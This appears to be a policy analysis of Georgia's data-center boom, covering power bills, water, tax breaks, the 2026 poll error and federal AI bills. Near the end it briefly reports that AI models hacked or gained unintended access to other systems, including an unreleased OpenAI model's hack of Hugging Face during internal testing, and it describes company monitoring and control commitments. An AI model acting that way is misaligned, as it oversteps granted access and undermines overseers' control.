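The PSC has a separate staff that represents the public in its cases. In November 2025, that staff opposed most of Georgia Power's expansion. They recommended approving 3,125 MW, according to The Augusta Press' *Tentative agreement with Georgia Power could mean new capacity for data centers*. In testimony covered by Rough Draft Atlanta (2025), staff witnesses estimated that the full request would require nearly $3.5 billion in new revenue a year by 2030. That would add about $20 a month to the average household's bill.

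Even if all 2.7 million of Georgia Power's customers were households, the $20 a month in that warning would raise about $650 million a year, less than a fifth of the $3.5 billion. Businesses and other large users, including data centers, would have to pay the rest.

In December the staff changed their position after Georgia Power agreed to a guarantee. In its next rate case, the company must credit households with enough revenue from large customers to put at least $8.50 a month of "downward pressure" on a typical bill in 2029, 2030 and 2031. If the data centers don't come, Georgia Power must cover the shortfall. PSC chairman Jason Shaw said data centers or the company would pay for the new infrastructure and "existing customers will not", according to the Georgia Public Service Commission's *Georgia PSC Commissioners Approve Agreement for New Power Infrastructure* (2025).

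"Downward pressure" means a bill $8.50 lower than it would have been without that revenue, so the bill can still rise if other costs add more than that. Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, an advocacy group that opposed the plan, argues that bills will rise because the staff's $20 outweighs the $8.50. The group is right about what the phrase means, but subtracting one number from the other isn't reliable, because they come from different models and the staff made their estimate before the guarantee existed.

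The bigger weakness is that the guarantee ends in 2031, while customers will pay for the plants for decades. Groups challenging the decision also say the promise is far from ironclad, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported. The PSC replies that it has time to change or reverse its approval if Georgia Power doesn't sign enough contracts. By the final hearings, the company had signed contracts for nearly 2,000 MW in six months, according to Now Habersham's *Georgia Power’s data center-driven energy expansion plan faces final hearings*. That is about a fifth of the capacity the PSC approved.

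The evidence that data centers pose a financial risk to households is strong, since the PSC's own experts estimated its size. Whether data centers will raise bills is still uncertain and may not be clear until well into the 2030s.

### What has happened to bills so far

Georgia Power's rate increases since late 2022 had added about $43 to the average customer's bill by January 2025, according to company data cited by The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Georgia Power poised to freeze base rates until 2028* (2025) reported six increases in that period.

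The plants approved in December 2025 can't have caused those increases, because none of them will enter service before late 2027. The PSC has frozen base rates, which cover most fixed costs, through 2028. The freeze doesn't cover fuel or storm costs, and in 2025 Georgia Power planned to seek about $860 million for storm damage, mostly from Hurricane Helene.

In May 2026 the PSC approved changes that lower a typical household's bills by about $50 a year, according to Georgia Power's *Georgia PSC approves plan to lower overall rates, deliver annual savings* (2026). The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Georgia Power agrees to modest bill relief* (2026) reports a similar saving of $4 a month, even with about $6 in new fuel and storm costs, so other charges must have fallen by about $10. Neither this saving nor the earlier increases show whether data centers raise or lower bills.

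Critics also point to a longer trend. According to an opinion piece in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026), residential rates have risen three times as fast as industrial rates since 2010. That may be a reason to ask whether Georgia treats households fairly, but it is weak evidence about data centers' effect on rates because much of the period came before the AI boom.

The Georgia Public Service Commission (2026) ordered a hearing, due by the end of 2026, on how Georgia Power credits the revenue from customers on real-time pricing, whose rates change with the cost of power. Depending on the outcome, other customers could pay less for fuel. Georgia Power could later ask to recover the difference, and critics could argue that only large users such as data centers should pay it.

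### Water

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, and how much water it needs depends on how it removes that heat. With evaporative cooling, some of the water turns to vapor and carries the heat away, so the operator has to keep adding water. A closed-loop system keeps circulating the same liquid past the computers.

Evaporation can use a lot of water. Each liter that evaporates removes about 2.4 megajoules of heat, and a data center running at 100 MW produces 100 megajoules every second. If evaporation removed all of it, the daily water use would be:

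100 × 86,400 seconds / 2.4 = 3.6 million liters, or about 950,000 gallons

That is roughly what 3,000 American homes use, at 300 gallons each. The calculation is for one extreme case, and real sites can differ widely. Many use outside air or mechanical chillers for at least part of the year, and few run at full power all the time.

New racks of AI chips that draw 100 kilowatts can only be cooled with closed loops, according to CBRE, whereas older servers drew 3 to 10 kilowatts per rack and could be cooled with air. But a closed loop only moves heat away from the chips, and the building still consumes water if it releases that heat through an evaporative cooling tower. Fans and chillers avoid this water use but generally need more electricity, and some power plants use water to generate it.

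Residents therefore can't tell from a promise of "closed-loop cooling" how much water a site will use. They would need to know the site's expected use on a hot day and whether the supply is drinking water or treated wastewater. Even the Georgia Chamber of Commerce, which promotes data centers, includes a check on water capacity in its program for communities that want to attract them, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution.

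Justice and Shepherd wrote that data centers often need a constant flow of water and in some cases strain aging pipes and treatment plants. Their evaluation has no measurements for individual Georgia sites, so it supports the concern only in general terms. The case for a statewide water problem is much weaker than the case for a financial risk on power bills, but a single large site could still seriously burden a small water system.

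### Noise, land and air

Data center noise comes mainly from cooling equipment and backup generators. How much neighbors hear depends on the site's design and the distance to the nearest home, so a complaint about one data center is poor evidence about another. A loud data center is a real problem for people who live next to it, regardless of the average noise level across the state.

Land use is easier to verify. One project proposed in February 2026 would put five buildings totaling nearly 1.6 million square feet on 232 acres in Union City, southwest of Atlanta. CBRE expects that more powerful computers could eventually reduce the land data centers need, but it hasn't seen this happen yet. Developers are looking beyond metro Atlanta to rural Georgia.

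Data centers contribute to air pollution through backup generators on the site and power plants that may be far away. In a 2024 review summarized by Justice and Shepherd, Virginia's legislative auditors noted that permits limit generator emissions but that the industry's growth would add to environmental pressures. The evidence on power plants is stronger. Georgia Power's expansion relies on gas for more than half its capacity, and burning gas releases carbon dioxide and other pollutants. The added emissions will depend on how often the plants run.

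### What the sales tax exemption costs the state

Since 2018, Georgia has let qualifying data centers buy servers and some construction materials without paying state or local sales tax. In a county with more than 50,000 people, the investment must total at least $250 million and create 25 jobs that pay at least 110% of the county's average wage. In the smallest counties, $25 million and five jobs are enough.

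The state sales tax is 4%, and local taxes average another 3.49%. A company exempt from both saves about $75 million on $1 billion worth of servers, $40 million of which would have gone to the state. It saves again when it replaces them. About 20% of a data center's equipment needs replacing every year, according to industry sources cited in the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Fiscal Note for Senate Bill 410* (2026).

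Justice and Shepherd estimated that the exemption cost the state $474 million in 2025, up from $18 million in 2018, and projected a cost of $867 million for 2030. The governor's budget office first expected the state to waive $327 million in the fiscal year ending in June 2026, then raised its estimate to $2.5 billion, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia’s sales tax breaks for data centers tally more than $2.5 billion* (2026).

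The $2.5 billion includes local taxes and a second exemption, for large purchases of computer equipment. Adding local taxes to Justice and Shepherd's figures gives a little over $1 billion for the same year, so the second exemption or different growth assumptions must explain the difference. If lawmakers ended only the first exemption, 82% of the equipment purchases could still be tax-free under the second until the end of 2028, according to the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Fiscal Note for Senate Bill 408* (2026).

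### What the state gets back

The return on the exemption depends on how many data centers would have come to Georgia without it. In 2022, state evaluators assumed that the exemption was responsible for 90% of the state's data centers. Justice and Shepherd had much better data, including tax records and a national list of data centers. Using a statistical model that accounted for electricity prices, wages and other differences between states, they estimated 30%.

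In a summary on Christmas Eve 2025, the state auditor credited the exemption with 28,350 construction-related jobs and 5,471 jobs from operations. In January, the auditor cut those figures to 8,505 and 1,641 without explaining the error, GPB (2026) reported. The new figures are 30% of the old ones. The auditor had evidently first given the exemption credit for every data center in the state.

After the correction, the exemption brought in $41.5 million in additional state tax in 2025, according to the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025). That is about 9 cents for every dollar waived. This slightly understates the return, because the state didn't lose tax on data centers that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. If those made up 30% of the total, the state lost about $332 million, and the return was 12 or 13 cents per dollar lost.

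On the same reasoning, the exemption would pay for itself in state taxes only if it were responsible for about 77% of Georgia's data centers. The 2022 assumption of 90% is above that threshold, but the newer estimate is far below it. Justice and Shepherd acknowledge that the true share is unknown, so the exact loss is uncertain, but their estimate would have to be very wrong for the state to gain tax revenue from the exemption.

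Supporters of the exemption can cite a more favorable figure from the same evaluation. Each dollar of revenue lost from 2018 to 2030 is associated with $2.86 of added economic activity, compared with $1.32 if the state collected the dollar and spent it on public services. The $2.86 counts income to workers and businesses, not money the state can spend, and most of it comes from construction. The exemption does slightly worse on jobs. The evaluation credits it with 10,146 jobs in 2025, while state spending of $474 million would support about 10,400.

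Few data center jobs are permanent. Justice and Shepherd estimated that Georgia's operating data centers directly employed 1,873 people in 2025, or about 30 per site.

The industry argues that Georgia needs the exemption because at least 37 states offer something similar. Justice and Shepherd agree that ending it could discourage companies from investing in the long term. They also found that companies usually consider tax breaks late in their search, after narrowing the list by electricity costs, infrastructure and the risk of natural disasters.

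### What counties gain

Local governments have more to gain from data centers than the state does. Christopher Kimm, an executive at the data center operator Equinix, told the AJC that the exemption in effect trades state sales tax for local property tax.

Justice and Shepherd combined four large projects in metro Atlanta into one typical complex of three buildings, worth $2.28 billion. Georgia taxes property on 40% of its value, and the average local rate was 3.68%, so the annual bill was $33.6 million. Local tax breaks reduced it by 17%, leaving $27.8 million for the county, schools and other local bodies. That is a large sum for a property that brings few new residents who need services. Chris Clark, the Georgia Chamber's president, calls such projects "lifelines" for some rural communities.

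But the sales taxes waived on the same complex are also large. Its equipment was worth about $1.8 billion, so the exemption would waive roughly $135 million on the initial purchase. Replacing a fifth of the equipment each year would waive another $27 million annually, almost exactly what the complex pays in property tax. That property tax is a real gain if the exemption brought the complex to Georgia, but if it would have come anyway, the public as a whole gains little from trading sales tax for property tax, even though the county does well.

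Four projects are a small sample, and the $27.8 million isn't guaranteed. Servers make up nearly 80% of the property's value and depreciate quickly, so the total falls unless the owner keeps replacing them. Counties also have to assess the property correctly, and critics have accused Fulton County, which includes most of Atlanta, of undervaluing data centers. But some companies may seek fewer tax breaks. Microsoft said in January 2026 that it would stop seeking local ones.

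## What the November election revealed about the poll and the issues

Georgians didn't vote on AI in November, so no election result can confirm the poll's AI figures. But the same 1,000 people also told the AJC how they would vote for governor and senator, and those answers were far from the results. The table uses the statewide percentages from *Election Results* (Davis, 2026), which date from shortly after Election Day. *It's official* (Tagami, 2026) reports that Georgia's secretary of state has since certified the Democratic wins.

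| | AJC poll, October 7–15 | Election result |
|---|---|---|
| Keisha Lance Bottoms (Democrat) | 45% | 54.3% |
| Rick Jackson (Republican) | 46% | 45.7% |
| Undecided on governor | 8% | |
| Jon Ossoff (Democrat) | nearly 48% | 59.0% |
| Mike Collins (Republican) | 40% | 41.0% |
| Undecided on senator | nearly 12% | |

The poll had Jackson ahead by 1 point, but Bottoms won by 8.6, so the poll missed the margin by 9.6 points. Ossoff led by 7 or 8 points in the poll and won by 18, a miss of 10 or 11. Both Republicans finished within a point of their share in the poll, so nearly all of the difference came from the Democrats finishing above theirs.

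Chance doesn't explain an error this large. The margin of error for the lead in the governor's race was about 5.9 points, or 7.7 after applying the design effect from Annenberg's survey. Other pollsters also missed in the same direction. Pew Research Center's *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (2026) found that polling averages understated the Democratic margin by 8.2 points in Georgia's governor's race and 8.9 points in its Senate race. These errors were among the largest in the 27 races for governor and senator, where the mean was about 4 points.

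The Atlanta Journal-Constitution describes its earlier polls as "on the mark" for governor in 2018 and 2022 and for president in 2020 and 2024. They did well both before and after the center began weighting by party.

### The same error in both races

The poll was much more accurate about the gap between the two Democrats. Its margin for Ossoff was about 9 points higher than its margin for Bottoms, and in the election the difference was 9.4 points. Bluestein and Minshew (2026), in *Georgia still has split-ticket voters. But they didn’t decide the election*, reviewed about 4 million ballot images and found nearly 187,000 people who voted for both Jackson and Ossoff. That is a little under 5% of the ballots, but it is enough to produce the whole difference because each of these voters lowered Bottoms's margin by one vote and raised Ossoff's by one.

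The poll's errors in the two races were nearly identical, so they probably had a shared cause, such as a sample with too few Democrats or a late shift toward the whole party. A cause specific to one candidate, such as Jackson's spending, would have affected one race more than the other. The match also gives slightly more reason to trust the answers to the AI questions, since the poll evidently could detect differences in how some voters felt about two candidates of the same party.

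### Who turned out

The electorate was more Democratic than many pollsters expected. In Strength In Numbers' *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (2026), the data journalist G. Elliott Morris argues that turnout explains most of the national polling error. He estimated that Kamala Harris's 2024 voters turned out at about 1.14 times the rate of Trump's.

Trump won Georgia by about 2 points in 2024. If the same ratio held there and nobody changed sides, the state's 2026 voters would have backed Harris by 4 or 5 points in 2024, and turnout would have moved the margin by about 6.5 points. A poll weighted to match the 2024 electorate would have missed that shift, which is about two-thirds of the AJC's error on the governor's race. The AJC hasn't published its party target, but the shares estimated earlier, with slightly more Republicans than Democrats, would fit a target based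 on the 2024 electorate.

Georgia's turnout records suggest the same, although analysts disagree on the size of the changes. Bonier (2026), in *What Happened in Georgia*, found that turnout fell 2 points from the 2022 midterm among white voters and rose 5 points among Black voters. ABC News' *What led to Democrats' sweeping victories in Georgia* (2026), using L2's records, found that turnout fell 8 points among white voters and barely changed among Black voters. In both analyses, Black turnout rose by 7 or 8 points relative to white turnout.

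The AJC's likely-voter screen may have increased the poll's error because it excluded people who hadn't voted since 2022. Strength In Numbers found that screens based on past voting were the least accurate this year. In the last three weeks of the campaign, public polls reported results for both registered and likely voters 32 times. The likely-voter figure was more Republican in 25 of those cases, and in those 25 it missed the result by an average of 4.4 points, compared with 2.6 for the registered-voter figure.

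There is a limit to how much the AJC's test can explain. Bonier counted 340,449 Georgians who voted in 2026 but not in 2024, about 8% of the electorate. Everyone the test wrongly excluded must be in this group, since a vote in 2024 was enough to pass. Nationally, people who skipped 2024 but said they would definitely vote in 2026 favored Democrats by about 50 points. If all 340,449 leaned that way and the test excluded every one of them, the margin among the remaining voters (*m*) must satisfy:

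0.08 × 50 + 0.92 × *m* = 8.6

This gives Bottoms a 5-point lead among the voters who could have passed the test. Excluding the others would have reduced her lead by at most about 3.6 points, well short of 9.6. The effect was probably smaller, because some of those others had voted in 2022 or in the 2026 primary and could have passed.

### Republicans who didn't answer and didn't vote

Republicans were hard to reach in 2026, a kind of problem that weighting by party is meant to solve. In Florida, the president of St. Pete Polls said his firm had to contact twice as many Republicans as Democrats to get the right proportions, according to WUFT's *How accurate are preelection polls, and can you trust them?* (2026).

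Whether a pollster should correct for this depends on why people don't answer. Republicans who distrust pollsters but always vote need to be represented, and a reasonable way to do that is to give extra weight to the Republicans who do answer. But some Republicans may ignore the pollster because they have lost interest in the election, and then not vote. Weighting the sample back to the usual party balance would wrongly count them as voters.

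Matt Towery, a veteran pollster, said in FOX 13's *Polling after the 2026 midterms* (2026) that pollsters had assumed Republicans were afraid to talk, when many of them didn't care. In the AJC's poll, Republicans were much less enthusiastic about their choices than Democrats were. In hindsight, that gap looks more like a forecast of turnout than a distortion to correct for.

The difference in turnout, together with weighting that failed to account for it, is the most likely main cause of the error. The two are hard to separate because a correct party target would have fixed the effect of both. Pew Research Center says it is too early to identify the sources of the error, and lists weighting and likely-voter models among the questions for further study.

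Turnout also explains only part of the result in Georgia. Bluestein, Lamm and Minshew (2026) found in *Behind the collapse of the Republican coalition in Georgia* that about 225,000 more people voted for governor than in 2022, yet Jackson got about 200,000 fewer votes than Brian Kemp had. Some of Kemp's voters stayed home and others switched parties, but the totals alone can't show how many did each.

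ABC News' figures suggest that a substantial number of voters switched to the Democrats. Democrats lost Georgia's white voters by 49 points in the 2022 governor's race and by 31 in 2026. According to ABC, higher white turnout would probably not have saved the Republicans.

Trump voters who switched to Democrats matter for judging the poll only if the AJC's interviewers failed to find them. FOX 13 reported that polls in several states, including Georgia, underestimated how many Trump voters had switched. Strength In Numbers found no such problem in its own national poll. In that poll, 9% of Trump voters who said they would definitely vote backed Democrats for the House, compared with 7% in a large survey of actual voters. Both could be right, since Georgia's polling error was about twice the average.

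### Undecided voters and late changes

Undecided voters probably explain only part of the difference between the poll and the result. Adding all of them to the Democrats would give Bottoms 53% and Ossoff 60%, close to their actual shares. But undecided voters rarely all go the same way, and the figures for independents suggest that they didn't in the governor's race.

In the AJC's poll, independents favored Bottoms by 43% to 38%, with 18% undecided. Bluestein and Minshew reported that independents ultimately backed her by roughly 10 points, or about 55% to 45%. That implies she gained about 12 points from undecided independents and Jackson gained about 7. Her lead in the group grew by only 5 points, which added 1 or 2 points to her statewide margin, since independents were probably between 20% and 36% of the sample. The comparison is rough because the two surveys may define independents differently.

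Voters who had already chosen a candidate could also have changed their minds after October 15. Before the election, the political scientist Costas Panagopoulos said that late developments can always cause a gap between polls and results (Stevenson, 2026, *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections*). There is little evidence of a large late shift, though. In Strength In Numbers interviews from October 13 to 19, people who said they would definitely vote already favored Democrats by about as much as the final electorate did. According to Bonier, Ossoff's lead in the early vote was large enough for him to win without any Election Day votes, so he can't have needed a swing in the last few days to win.

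### Whether pollsters copied each other

Pollsters sometimes adjust an unusual result toward what others have found, or decide not to publish it. This practice, called herding, makes a polling average look more certain than it is. The AJC's Senate result was close to the average, which had Ossoff ahead by 9 points according to Talking Points Memo's *How Much Did Polls Underestimate Democrats?* (2026). The AJC's result for governor was also close to the average, since the error Pew reported for that race implies an average with Bottoms and Jackson almost tied.

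Pollsters who use similar turnout assumptions will make similar mistakes without looking at each other's work, so similar results aren't proof of herding. A proper test would check whether the polls varied less than they should by chance alone. With 1,000 interviews each, the leads in separate polls should typically differ from the average by about 3 points, or about 4 after weighting. Nothing published so far suggests that the University of Georgia changed its result to match anyone else's.

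### What the error means for the AI results

If the poll's entire error came from having too many Republicans and too few Democrats, correcting it would mean moving about 5.3% of the sample from Republican to Democratic. The error in the governor's race was 9.6 points, and with 3% of each party crossing over, moving 1% of the sample changes the margin by about 1.8 points.

The effect on the AI questions is much smaller, because the party gaps were only 21 and 32 points:

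Regulation: 0.053 × 21 = 1.1 points

Data centers: 0.053 × 32 = 1.7 points

| | AJC poll | With the corrected party mix |
|---|---|---|
| Governor's race | Jackson by 1 | Bottoms by 8.6 |
| Want more AI regulation | 69% | 70% |
| Oppose more data centers | 61% | 63% |

The first row matches the result by design. The Senate race is a slightly better check because the calculation didn't use it. If party loyalty was similar there, the same change would raise Ossoff's lead to about 17 points, close to his actual margin of 18.

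So an error that changed who led the governor's race would barely affect the AI results, and would make both majorities slightly larger. This assumes that the Democrats and Republicans in the poll had the same views on AI as those who voted, because changing the party mix can't correct for a difference within a party.

Such a difference is possible, because Republicans who answer a long phone survey may trust institutions more than other Republicans and be more open to federal rules. If the true figure for Republicans were 50% rather than 61%, support for regulation among all voters would fall by almost 4 points, to about 65%. The overall majority would disappear only if the poll overstated support by an average of 19 points across all groups. The majority on data centers would disappear with an error of 11 points, which is less far-fetched but still large.

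The candidate results give some idea of how large the poll's error on the issues might be. Among respondents who had chosen a candidate, Bottoms had 49.5% and Ossoff 54.5%, which were 4 or 5 points below their shares in the election. If the poll overstated support for regulation and opposition to data centers by 5 points each, the actual figures would be 64% and 56%.

Age is another possible source of error. Bonier found that turnout among voters under 30 rose by more than 6 points from 2022. Nationally, young people are less likely to call for more AI regulation but may be more opposed to data centers. But if young voters' share of the poll was 5 points too low, and they differed from everyone else by 20 points, each result would move by only 1 point.

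### How much data centers mattered to voters

A large majority can hold an opinion that has little effect on how its members vote. Political scientists call an issue's importance to a voter's choice its salience, and the AJC's questions on AI didn't measure salience.

In NBC News' national exit poll, 23% of voters called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. The economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial issue. The two networks may have used the same interviews, so the CBS report may not be independent confirmation.

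These figures are national. *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities* (Trish, 2026) reports that 68% of Black voters called data centers major or crucial. Black voters make up a much larger share of the electorate in Georgia than nationally, so Georgia's figures could be a few points higher.

The 56% probably overstates how many votes the issue changed. When a pollster asks about one issue at a time, people can call all of them major. A lifelong Democrat who dislikes data centers can truthfully call them a major issue, but would still have voted for Bottoms if nobody had proposed building one. Trish reported that about two-thirds of the voters in the 56% were Democrats.

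Republicans are a better test, since opposing data centers could have given them a reason to leave their party. CBS found that most Republicans opposed a data center in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. For most of them, the issue didn't outweigh their other reasons for voting Republican. A small number of defections could still matter in a close race, but Georgia's races weren't close.

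Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), written by survey researchers, reports on a national survey of 1,000 adults from August. Opponents of data centers were more likely to plan to vote for Democrats, even after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographic traits. The link is therefore less likely to exist only because Democrats dislike data centers. But other causes, such as anger at Trump or at rich technology executives, could still lead people both to oppose data centers and to vote Democratic.

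The same survey casts doubt on the idea that data centers mattered mainly as a symbol of the cost of living. When asked to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment and only 10% singled out utility costs.

In Georgia, Bottoms had promised a statewide pause on data centers, and PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) counted her among the Democrats who won governorships with hard-line positions on them. But she got nearly 200,000 fewer votes than Ossoff. She also did worse than Josh McLaurin, the Democrat elected lieutenant governor, who won 56% of the vote according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Historic election reshapes Georgia's political future* (2026). The promised pause may have helped her, since she beat an opponent with far more money, but it didn't separate winning Democrats from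 losing ones, because every Democrat running statewide won.

### The counties with data center projects

Humans First, a conservative group that campaigns on AI, compared counties with and without large data center projects. A week after the election, Fox News published the analysis in *Red counties with data center projects swung away from GOP in midterms* (2026). The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that the shift toward Democrats in the 28 Georgia counties with such projects was 3.3 points greater than the median.

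Chance is probably not the main problem with this finding. If the shifts in Georgia's 159 counties typically differed from their average by 6 points, the average for 28 counties picked at random would usually be within about 2 points of the average for all 159, so a difference of 3.3 points would be unusual.

But developers look for land near power lines, fiber-optic cables and customers, which often means the growing suburbs around Atlanta. Those suburbs had been moving toward Democrats for a decade, as new residents arrived and college-educated voters left the Republican Party. Counties with data centers could therefore have shifted more than the median even if no voter in them had heard of the projects.

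The median is also a poor comparison because it gives a rural county with a few thousand voters the same weight as Fulton County. A fairer analysis would match each county that has a project with a county that has none but is similar in growth, income, racial makeup and voting history. It would also check whether voting in the two counties had been shifting at the same rate before the project was announced.

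Other causes produced far larger shifts. The biggest in the state was in Whitfield County in northwest Georgia, which Trump won by 44 points in 2024 and Collins won by 13, according to Bluestein and colleagues. Whitfield has a large Hispanic population, and Bonier found that Hispanic turnout across Georgia rose by 12 points from 2022. If the mix of voters or their views of Trump can move a county by 31 points, small differences in either could easily produce a shift of 3.3 points.

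County totals also can't show who changed their vote. Additional Democratic votes in a county with a data center might come from people living next to the site or from newcomers 20 miles away who care mostly about grocery prices. Results from precincts near the sites would be more informative.

The ballot images that Bluestein and Minshew reviewed could be used for another test of whether data centers affected how people voted. If they did, Bottoms should have come closer to Ossoff's share of the vote in counties with projects than in counties without them, because she, unlike Ossoff, promised a pause. Comparing two candidates on the same ballots would remove much of the effect of turnout and of feelings about Trump, although it would work less well if voters also saw Ossoff as an opponent of data centers.

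Even if the projects caused the entire difference, they wouldn't explain the result of the governor's race. Bottoms won by 8.6 points, and an extra 3.3 points in 28 counties adds less than 3.3 points to the statewide margin. The comparison would miss any effect data centers had on voters everywhere in Georgia, including those worried about their power bills in counties without a project.

Local referendums are the clearest evidence that people will vote against data centers when asked directly. Voters approved limits in 46 of 47 local measures nationwide, by Humans First's count, while Trish counted 40 of 41. But these communities were probably unusually hostile to data centers, since opponents there had organized well enough to get a measure on the ballot, and none of them were in Georgia.

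## Who can act on AI and data centers in Washington and Georgia

The poll's AI question was about the US government, where Congress and the president share the power to regulate. Data centers are mostly a state and local matter. Counties and cities decide where companies can build them, the PSC oversees Georgia Power, and the legislature and governor control state taxes and agencies.

### The accord between Trump and the AI companies

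On September 29, 2026, eight days before the poll's interviews began, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the company signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which also develop AI models, did not sign.

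The companies agreed to four layers of control, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and after release. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor assesses it, and an independent committee of the board makes sure the company fixes any problems. The controls should also keep models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The companies had been disclosing failures of this kind all summer.

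The accord has no penalties, and it doesn't specify who picks the auditors or what standards they apply, so a company could hire a lenient auditor and still keep its promise. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Musk described it as "grading each other's homework" and considered that better than companies checking only their own, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). The companies were already taking some of the steps or had already promised to.

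Supporters see the accord as a way to add some oversight without slowing innovation. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, argued that it can't work for long because a company that spends time on safety risks falling behind one that doesn't. He called this a "collective action problem" in MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. By his reasoning, even a company that wants to be careful has a reason to cut corners if it can't be sure its competitors won't.

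The accord had no deadlines when the university interviewed voters in October. The companies agreed to the first ones on December 3, when they met with administration officials. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for its controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The dates will make it easier to tell whether the companies meet their commitments, but a company that misses a deadline still faces no penalty.

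In June, Trump ordered federal agencies to design a process that, like the accord, is voluntary and lets developers give the government up to 30 days of early access to their most advanced models, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). Developers who take part remain free to release their models afterward.

The accord, which Trump signed, says it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. Supporters of regulation can cite that passage when making their case to him.

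### The three main bills in Congress

By early December, members of Congress had made three major proposals on frontier AI (the largest and most capable models). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, found that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The proposals differ mainly in who tests the models and what a company must do before releasing one.

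| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (D) | Sen. Adam Schiff (D) | Reps. Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) |
| Who tests the models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main safeguard before release | Outside review, with no binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Federal safety standards that models must meet |
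| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three. Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23 with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Frontier developers would have to publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside reviews, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). A new under secretary of commerce would license the reviewers. That would fill one of the accord's gaps, since companies could no longer choose any reviewer they liked. The government could suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and companies that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties, according to *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (WLRN, 2026).

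Trahan has since revised the bill to widen incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when companies use AI to build more advanced AI. Obernolte hasn't signed on to the new version, so the bill, which began with sponsors from both parties, may lose its leading Republican.

Schiff's MONITOR Act, announced on December 3, would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. Similarly, drug manufacturers have to show that a drug is safe before they can sell it. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would largely formalize what the Trump administration already does. If they are right, the bill would change less for companies than the word "license" suggests, though they could no longer refuse.

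The SAFE AI Act is the strictest proposal. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before employees could use them. The government could also limit how fast a company's models become more capable and require human oversight of AI development. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which could cover a case like OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face. Violations would carry civil penalties (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

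The bill's main weakness is that most of it would take effect 18 months after passage. If Trump signed it in July 2027, those parts would start in January 2029, the month his term ends, but the power to stop a dangerous model in an emergency would begin almost immediately.

All three bills include a federal regulator, an idea that a clear majority of Georgia's Republicans supported in PPC's survey. But the bills focus on frontier models and the companies that make them, so they would do little for Georgians who want more regulation because of fake campaign videos or scam calls.

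A narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, could pass sooner. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown and fine a company up to $20 million a day for refusing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, but it might not have covered that incident. The hack began in an internal test with an unreleased model, and the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems that a company offers to others.

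### What stands between the bills and law

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and bills that haven't passed by then expire. Obernolte had hoped for a House vote in December on a package that included the FRONTIER Act. Without that vote, sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in January.

The new Congress should be friendlier, since Democrats will control both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) counted at least 259 Democrats and 173 Republicans in the House, and a 56–44 Democratic majority in the Senate, in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Georgia's senators, Jon Ossoff and Raphael Warnock, are both Democrats.

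The Democratic majorities are large but not large enough to pass a law without Republicans. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans unless they changed the rules. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 House members and 67 senators if everyone voted. Democrats would need about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to reach that. The three main bills have one Republican sponsor in total so far.

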